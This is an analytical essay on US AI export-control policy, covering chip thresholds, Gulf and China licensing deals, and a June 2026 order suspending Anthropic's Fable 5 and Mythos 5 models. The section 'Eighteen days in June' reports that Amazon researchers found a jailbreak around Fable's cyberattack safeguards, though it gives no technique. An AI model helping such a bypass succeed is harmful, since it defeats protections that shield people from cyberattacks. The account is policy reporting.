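In 2023, BIS tried a middle course by letting exporters of some chips below its strictest limits send a notification and wait 25 days instead of applying for a licence. Kelley Drye's *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* warned companies not to assume that clearance would be routine, since BIS meant to review the transactions for security concerns. The process let officials examine products near the limit, much as the encryption reviews of 2000 had. Nvidia avoided it with the H20, which it had designed to fall below the lower limits as well. A notification requirement covers chips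 designed to avoid the strictest limits only if its own lower limits are below the performance a company is willing to accept.

### Should the limit be secret?

Critics say published limits help evaders design chips that fall just below them. The H20 is good evidence for this, since Nvidia must have chosen its performance score of 2,368 to stay under the limit. If BIS had said only that it would refuse chips "useful for advanced AI", Nvidia would have had to guess, and it might have left a wider margin or made no special chip at all. But Nvidia could have asked BIS about a design, as companies did with encryption products, and a private answer would have been just as useful to it as a published limit.

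The criticism applies much less to smuggling. A vague limit doesn't make customs forms harder to forge, but it does make forgeries harder for others to spot. Banks, shipping firms and foreign customs officers see parts of a transaction that BIS never sees, but they can help only if they know what to look for. A Malaysian customs officer can compare a model number with a list but can't work out whether Washington would consider a sale unwise. BIS has accepted this argument at least in part. It described its January 2025 requirements for chip factories as "objective, bright-line rules", and in December 2024 it published eight new "red flags" to help exporters recognise risky deals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

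Publishing red flags has a small drawback, because a careful smuggler will read them and avoid raising them. But to do so, a front company has to look like a real business, which requires premises, staff and a plausible history. Each of these costs money and leaves traces.

Tax authorities deal with the same problem by publishing tax rates and keeping secret how they choose whom to audit. BIS could likewise publish which chips and destinations require a licence, since exporters, banks and allies need that information. It could keep secret which customers it will inspect next month, which nobody outside the government needs to know. Keeping inspections secret would not help with chips like the H20, which are legal. To control those, BIS needs to limit memory and link speed as well as arithmetic speed, and be willing to change the limits soon after a company designs a chip to fall just within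 them.

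## What does a government gain and lose by bargaining over chip exports?

An official who can refuse a chip sale can also ask for something in return for allowing it. A government that follows a published rule gives up that power, because a country the rule allows to buy chips gets them whether or not it helps the United States with anything else, and a country the rule bars has no reason to offer anything.

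Buyers also differ in what they can offer. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) suggests that Washington press the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, and press India to lower trade barriers, buy less Russian oil and crack down on chip smuggling. A uniform rule could hardly include all these demands, because most make sense for only one country. The Biden administration had already bargained this way in 2024 over chips for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to the law firm Steptoe, G42 had to adopt new security measures and reduce its partnerships with Chinese technology companies.

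How much a government can get depends on what the buyer would do without a deal. Suppose American chips are worth 10 to a Gulf state, which could otherwise buy Chinese chips worth 6 to it. Washington can extract concessions worth up to 4. If Chinese chips improve until they are worth 9, Washington can extract only 1. If it drops its licence requirement before negotiating, it can extract nothing. The buyer must also believe that Washington would refuse a licence without a deal.

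### One framework for every country

With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the US government tried to keep some of this leverage without negotiating every sale. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries remained under the existing restrictions. Most countries were in the middle group, which faced limits on how many chips they could buy, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

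| Who wanted chips in a middle-group country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any company placing small orders | About 1,700 a year without a licence |
| The country as a whole | 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| A local data-centre company that BIS had approved | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 |
| An approved cloud company from the US or a close ally | 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country, 25 percent in the whole group |

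The rule also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies could not store these weights in countries under arms embargoes, and could export them only to organisations headquartered in the favoured group, under strict cybersecurity standards.

The rule stated that an agreement would double a country's national cap, so every middle-group government knew what it would gain from one. But the rule had no procedure for joining the favoured group, and Poland and Israel were among the partners who resented being left out. The small-order exemption was also easy to abuse. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a company could set up several shell organisations and claim 1,700 chips for each, so ten shells could collect 17,000 a year without submitting an application.

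The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster, the formal repeal in November 2026 deleted the control-list entry for model weights but kept the worldwide reach of US controls over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. No comparable framework replaced the rule. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July 2026 that he did not think the rule was "worth replacing".

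### The Gulf agreements

Since 2023, American companies had needed a licence to send advanced chips to the Gulf, so the administration could bargain by withholding licences. When Trump visited the region in May 2025, press reports described a preliminary agreement letting the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. In return, the UAE promised to finance US data centres at least as large and powerful as its own and to tighten its protections against chips being diverted. Saudi Arabia had pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Nvidia announced that it would supply an initial 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

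The licences took longer and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it was reportedly going to receive. But a GB300 scores at least twice as high as an H100 on BIS's measure, so G42's licence alone exceeded the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE without an agreement or special approval.

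Deliveries trailed further behind. In November of that year, Microsoft said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (roughly 6,800 H100s) in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September, it had received permission to send the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s.

Gulf funds were already investing heavily in the United States, so some of the pledged investment would probably have come without the chips. The security commitments are better evidence that bargaining achieved something, since neither country had much reason to accept American conditions on its data centres except to get American chips. But the detailed terms of the licences are not public, so outsiders can't judge how strict those conditions are. In return, Washington accepted that more of the world's most powerful computers would be in countries whose interests differ from its own. Critics allege that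 private business interests influenced the UAE deal, but the White House denies this.

In July 2026 the administration loosened a broad range of export controls on the UAE, including those on military equipment, spacecraft and AI chips. This rewarded an ally and spared officials some licensing work. It also left Washington with less to withhold the next time it wants something from the UAE.

### Can officials negotiate with everyone?

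The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that replacing the framework with bilateral deals would leave the government with "dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions" and too few staff to handle them. Officials might then give away valuable technology for minor concessions, such as extra purchases of soybeans, or applications might pile up until exports stopped by accident. The 2024 negotiations support the warning. The Biden administration took months to help broker an agreement between Microsoft and G42, and never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the UAE government.

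The Gulf deals of 2025 support it too, though less strongly. G42 waited six months for its licence after the presidents announced the agreement, even though it was a single company that both governments were eager to help. An average customer in a country without a presidential visit could expect to wait longer. However, some of G42's delay may have come from officials insisting on proper security terms.

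The article recommended keeping the country groups, moving friendly countries such as Poland and Israel into the favoured one, and bargaining only with a few important countries in the middle. That would reduce the number of negotiations. Each country would also know what it gets if talks fail, which makes a threat to walk away easier to believe.

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered making its bargaining over chip exports more uniform. A draft rule went to other agencies for review on 26 February, and Commerce withdrew it on 13 March, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Chip Export Policy in Limbo*. The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide. It reportedly tied approvals to agreements with the buyer's government and made foreign investment in US data centres a condition of large shipments.

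If those reports are right, the draft would have opened the Gulf arrangement to any country that met the published terms. Smaller allies would have known what to offer. But they would also have needed permission for chips that some of them could already buy freely, and many could not afford to build data centres in America. Officials said only that the discussions had been preliminary. A former official told Reuters that the administration was divided over how to achieve AI supremacy.

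### The H20 and the 15 percent share

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The government justified this by saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could not sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

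In July the government said it would grant licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to trade talks in which China had agreed to resume supplies of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. A published limit on chip exports could not have won that concession. But China had restricted the magnets only that April, in response to US tariffs, so the US was giving up a security control to regain supplies it had been receiving a few months earlier.

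In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the licensed chips in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. The share brought in almost nothing. Chinese regulators discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20 and summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. It reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million. The harm to security was also small, because few chips were sold.

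### Is a revenue share an illegal export tax?

Lawyers objected that the government could not legally sell permission to export. The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this to a harbour charge that the government called a fee. The Court struck down the charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which had little to do with how much an exporter used the harbour. A share of chip revenue has the same weakness because it rises with sales, while the work of processing a licence does not. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's powers, also forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

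In August 2025, the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it.

The defence that the companies paid voluntarily is weak, because a payment made to obtain a licence is not very voluntary. A better defence is that factories in Taiwan make these chips. If the chips go straight from Asia to China, nobody exports them from an American state, and the constitutional clause may not apply. This defence doesn't address the statutory ban on licence fees.

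The administration gave a more careful answer in its next bargain, the H200 deal that Trump announced in December 2025. In January 2026 he imposed the 25 percent charge as an import duty, under a law that lets the President restrict imports for national-security reasons. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that Nvidia cannot avoid the duty because the new case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will deny shipments to China from anywhere else, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States first. According to Tom's Hardware, officials collect the duty while the chips are in the country for inspection, and Nvidia then exports them to China.

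The Constitution allows import duties, so the government is in a stronger legal position charging one than taking a share of revenue. But a court might look at how the charge works in practice. Customs law normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer later exports, so the charge raises money only if exporters can't claim that refund. A duty on chips passing through on their way to China is then hard to distinguish from a tax on exporting them. Nvidia is the company best placed to sue, but it needs export licences from the same government.

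### The H200 licences

An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory. It scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measure. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler defended the sales, saying that under controlled conditions they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The hope is that Chinese developers will keep writing software for American chips and that their money will pay for American research.

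Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick after Trump's announcement with "serious concerns" about giving China potentially millions of chips generations ahead of its own. He asked for the evidence behind the decision. Under the January policy, BIS addressed some worries about American buyers by making applicants certify that sales to China would not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them. Those conditions protect US supply but do not limit what a Chinese buyer can train on the chips.

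The US approved far more chips for export than Chinese firms received. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports had been "minimal" and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

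Beijing's own case-by-case system was part of the explanation. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import permissions, and that Beijing required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. That requirement is hard to meet under American policy, which still presumes denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that want the chips outside China and Macau. Because US regulations treat Hong Kong as part of China, the two governments' conditions together seem to leave mainly Hong Kong and Macau as places where companies can keep most of their chips.

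Nvidia itself could not predict its sales to China. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late August the company still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country. It then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products there in the quarter to 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the company's chair as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing its market, which could refer to either government.

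Two days later the scale of the licences became public. Kessler had given Congress a confidential list of applications, and Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries received permission for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000.

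Tencent and Alibaba are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. Tencent and Alibaba have denied being military companies. Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, so their approvals are not evidence that officials ignored a Pentagon warning. Even so, the scale of the approvals shows how far the bargain had moved policy. Officials approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have limited India, a friendly country of similar population, to 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years unless it signed an agreement.

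An export licence reduces security only if the chips ship, so sales are a better guide to the security loss than approvals. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion in sales amounts to about 80,000 H200s. That is more than half the median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, and these chips arrived legally in one quarter. They are enough to train large models if the buyers can put them in one place.

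In return, the Treasury would have collected about $600 million if the 25 percent duty applied to the full sale price. That is roughly a hundredth of one percent of what the federal government raises in a year, so revenue can't justify the risk. The commercial argument would be stronger if Chinese companies were becoming dependent on Nvidia, but Beijing's import limits suggest it is determined to prevent this. The best remaining justification is diplomatic. Reuters describes the arrangement as one that Washington and Beijing negotiated, and Trump's announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping. If H200 sales helped preserve the wider trade truce, they may have been diplomatically valuable, though nobody outside the talks can say how much of the truce depended on them.

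### When other controls join the bargain

Once a government shows it will trade one security control, the other side can ask for more. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump in July 2026 of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". He pointed out that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

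AsiaOne also repeats a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Commerce, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, had held back from listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker ChangXin. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important too. Enforcement is important, but it can't restrict companies that aren't on the list.

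These decisions to leave companies off a list probably harm security more than the H20 sales did. They are also harder to count, because they may leave no record comparable to the one Congress can demand for a licence covering 75,000 chips. A company left off the list can keep whatever it buys in the meantime.

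## Can companies and allies know in advance what is allowed?

Nvidia could not forecast its sales to China while two governments decided case by case whether to allow them. Some of the best evidence on how this kind of uncertainty affects businesses comes from African firms seeking more ordinary permissions, such as operating licences and customs clearance.

### Same rule, different waits

Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues used World Bank interviews that asked 11,150 firms in 34 sub-Saharan countries how many days they had waited for a particular permission. They measured how much treatment varied under the same written policy by taking the gap, within each country, between the 10th percentile of waiting times (short waits) and the 90th (long waits).

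Enough firms answered questions about operating licences to compare 24 countries. The median wait ranged from one day in Rwanda to 21 days in Zambia and South Africa, but the gap between quick and slow firms within a typical country was larger, at 46 days. A quarter of firms in Zambia and South Africa had their licence within a week, while a quarter of those in Ghana, where the median was four days, waited at least two weeks. In the 12 countries with enough data on construction permits, the gap was also larger within a typical country (84 days) than between countries (68 days).

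Some of this spread is innocent, since firms misremember and a factory may need more checks than a restaurant. But the spread tended to be wider in countries where fewer firms said rules were applied consistently and predictably. About 52 percent of all the firms said they were not. Small firms said so more often than large ones, as one would expect if large firms have better connections.

The researchers also grouped firms by location, industry and size, and compared how fast the groups hired. Firms grew faster where managers spent more time with officials, presumably because this got them favourable deals. But they grew more slowly where that time varied a lot between similar firms. The average size of bribes had no clear link to hiring, but firms grew more slowly where bribes varied more. These are correlations, and a city with erratic officials may have other problems that hold firms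 back.

Firms seem to mind the unpredictability more than the payment. Interviewers described a businessman called Musyoka, who adds a bribe to his yearly licence application because applications without one get lost or delayed. More than half the firms asked in Zambia, Mozambique and Mali considered the bribe a minor obstacle to his business or none at all. In Nigeria 80 percent called it major or severe, but interviewers there had just asked firms several questions about corruption.

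Heavier written rules widened the gap between law and practice. The World Bank's *Doing Business* project calculated how long each procedure should take a firm that completed every formal step. In the interviews, even slow firms got an operating licence in about 60 days, whether the project's figure for starting a business was 60 days or more than 200. Bribes also tended to be larger and more uneven where the official procedures took longer.

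American agencies are more capable than most of those in the sample, so the effects may differ in size for export controls. But the same mechanism plausibly applies. When the published text doesn't predict what officials will do, firms study the officials instead, as AI developers had reason to do in June 2026.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to use classified tests to decide how much hacking ability makes an AI system a "covered frontier model". Other agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers.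 Under it, a developer could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

One section of the order said that nothing in it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limited only what that section could authorise and left the government's existing export powers alone. It was not a promise that developers needed no permission to release a model, though they could easily have read it as one. Another clause said the order created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government.

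A developer also could not tell on its own whether the order applied. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not define a covered frontier model. When the test is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model crosses the threshold.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems. According to an Axios report quoted in *The Once and Future Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times.

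Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to check the finding, and that the NSA confirmed it.

Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes a source who says Anthropic had heard nothing about such a threat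 before then. By either account, the company received a binding order less than a day after learning of the concern.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes it. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. This applied to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

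Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it was withdrawing a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick eased the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. That makes some sense, since officials could limit who used Mythos, while anyone could try to get around Fable's safeguards. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both, and Fable was publicly available again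 the next day.

By then the licence requirement had turned into a deal. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these two models and future ones. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give government testers earlier access and a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Another developer that took the same steps would still not know which of them had satisfied Lutnick.

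### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company considered this process not quite optimal. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

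In that article, Adam Conner argues that Anthropic's shutdown made such requests hard to refuse. OpenAI described the limited launch as part of its ongoing engagement with the government, and it may have agreed anyway. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its best product for two weeks, so the request implied a threat whether or not officials intended one.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

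Companies that have read the framework may find it predictable, but a start-up that hasn't seen it can't tell whether its next model needs a 30-day review, and its customers can't plan for a delay. In Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues' terms, this arrangement is closer to a closed deal than to a rule.

### The cryptography request

The government's next reported request was about research. Late in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. It said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies had restricted who could see the findings and were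 adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Secrecy has a better justification here than it had in June, because a published ban on studying a particular cipher would point attackers to that cipher. But the government could publish a procedure without revealing any findings, such as a rule that any laboratory that breaks a widely used cipher must tell the NSA and wait a fixed number of days before publishing. Currently, other AI developers don't know whether the request applies to them, and a university cryptographer may not know which questions the new safeguards will block.

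That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a private request to two companies gains only a little time.

### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which let Commerce skip the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce based the letter on two legal powers. The first covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter restricted nationals of every country. The second lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

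Both powers depend on an export taking place, but Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review article points to a precedent in ordinary software that weakens this argument. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It's hard to see why distillation should count as a release if that laborious process doesn't.

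Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. An answer that helps someone build such a tool could therefore be an export even if access to the model is not. But this argument would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Commerce had stopped foreigners from asking for anything. To defend the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the factual point in dispute.

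Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, while the Harvard Law Review article calls it novel and uncertain. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. BIS had also published advice, still in force, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. On 8 June, a careful lawyer would have had good grounds to tell Anthropic it needed no licence.

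The company had little chance to contest the order before it took effect. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for emerging technology, and when it had first raised its concerns with Anthropic. They also asked what evidence it had used, what would persuade it to lift the controls, who would decide, and whether other developers would receive similar letters. A company preparing to release a model would want answers to many of the same questions.

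A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left much less for a judge to stop.

### Was the surprise necessary?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. By his account, as Rozenshtein reports it, a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when it refused, they reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. If that account is accurate, the government had a case for acting quickly, because the model was already public and a regulation with a comment period would have taken months. Describing the flaw openly would also have shown attackers how to use it.

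Anthropic disputes that the flaw was serious. It says less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried eight other models, and all of them could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which included a competitor's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so government testers could check the claim. If the claim is true, the order deprived attackers of very little.

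Even by the government's account, officials withheld more than secrecy required. Commerce could have kept the technique secret and still said what standard the model had failed, such as not giving attackers more help than existing public models do. Speed explains why the letter of 12 June was short, but not why members of Congress still had to ask a week later what the criteria were. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the government was struggling to keep up with the technology and had hastily used a blunt instrument. That is a fair excuse for the response to a jailbreak nobody expected, but officials had known about Mythos's hacking abilities since April.

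The libertarian Cato Institute judged the order against basic principles of the rule of law: people should be able to know the rules in advance and adjust their behaviour, and officials should act only where they have clear authority. It also argued that like cases should be treated alike, so Commerce should also have sent letters to other developers whose models had similar abilities. The digital-rights group EFF likewise pointed out that other developers faced only voluntary testing. This difference encouraged suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

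Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He objects that no statute sets out when a president may restrict a model or how a company can appeal. Anthropic takes a similar position. Its statement of 12 June said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent process set by statute.

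### Customers, allies and rival developers

The European Union had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, and Anthropic offered it access in early June. The letter blocked that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The organisations that regained access on 26 June were all American. Allied governments that wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems had to wait, though they had no part in causing or settling the dispute.

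The Miami Herald reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sent Lutnick an open letter. According to EFF's summary, they argued that the controls kept defenders from using the best models to fix vulnerabilities, while adversaries had models nearly as capable. The harm was probably limited, because the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and defenders could still use slightly weaker models, but nobody knew on 12 June how long it would last.

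That uncertainty can continue after the controls are lifted. Some European lawmakers said that Washington had shown it held a "kill switch" and that the EU needed its own AI. War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause pushes foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. Few customers would have switched in 18 days, but a bank choosing a supplier for the next five years might avoid American models simply because it believes another pause is possible.

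Developers also had to prepare for an order they might never receive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Such checks cost money and annoy users, but a developer without them would have to choose, as Anthropic did, between breaking the law and shutting down for everyone if it received such an order.

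The episode may even give developers that fear a sudden order a reason to publish their models' weights, which is the riskier way to release a model. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, noted that the government acted after release and that this won't always work, particularly with open-source models. Anthropic could comply within hours because it had kept the weights on its own servers. If it had published them, it could not have cut off access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that models with published weights have so far avoided export restrictions for this reason.

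### Published rules can disappear too

Governments can also abandon published rules overnight. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A few months later, his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation. That reasoning turned out to be a poor guide to how the same department would treat AI models 13 months later.

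Those two reversals removed burdens, so companies lost little beyond what they had spent preparing. But tightening a published rule can hurt companies, as it hurt Nvidia when the 2023 limits covered its A800 and H800 chips. Nvidia's 2025 losses on the H20 followed a private letter, but a new regulation could have stranded the same inventory.

Publishing the 2023 limits at least let competitors, customers and foreign governments read them on the day they appeared. Companies can also base arguments on published text, such as BIS's advice on remote computing, but this helps them only if the government feels bound to explain any departure from that text.

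The African interviews suggest that firms worry about how officials will apply the rules, a problem that keeping the rules unchanged would not solve. Interviewers asked firms in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal about the application of existing policies, and about 60 percent called uncertainty over this at least a moderate constraint.

### What each instrument leaves unknown

Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues separate four things a firm may not know: whether the written rules will change, what it takes to influence an official, whether a deal will last, and whether officials favour firms like it. Each way of controlling AI exposes companies to a different mix of these uncertainties.

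| Instrument | What a company can't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Whether the text will change | The 2023 limits caught chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with those of 2022 |
| Standard | Where officials will draw the line | Whether a jailbreak creates an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use |
| Discretion | Whether officials will act, when, and what will satisfy them | The letter of 12 June |
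| Deal | Whether the terms will last, and whether anyone else can get them | The relief of 30 June, which Commerce can withdraw |

A company with a deal still has to worry that the law will change, and also that an official will reconsider the deal or a successor will favor other companies. Anthropic faced all of these risks at once in June. Under the secret framework, by contrast, companies inside it mainly need to worry about revisions, while officials have almost complete discretion over everyone else.

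Allies are usually in a worse position than the company. Anthropic's engineers were at the Commerce Department by Monday 15 June, showing officials what the model could and couldn't do. European governments had no licence to apply for and no deal to negotiate, so their access depended on how well those meetings went.

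## Does case-by-case power lead to favouritism and corruption?

When one meeting can settle whether a company gets what it wants, the company has a reason to pay for a good result, whether in money, donations or silence. The economist Robert Klitgaard summed up the danger in *Controlling Corruption* (1988) with a formula:

corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability.

Monopoly means only one office can grant the permission, and accountability means officials must explain their decisions to someone who can overrule or punish them.

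Chip licensing has plenty of the first two. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that his department had wanted for months to blacklist the data-centre company Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Bessent blames Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on blacklist*). Accountability is limited because the Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency action and keeps applications confidential, although Congress can demand them.

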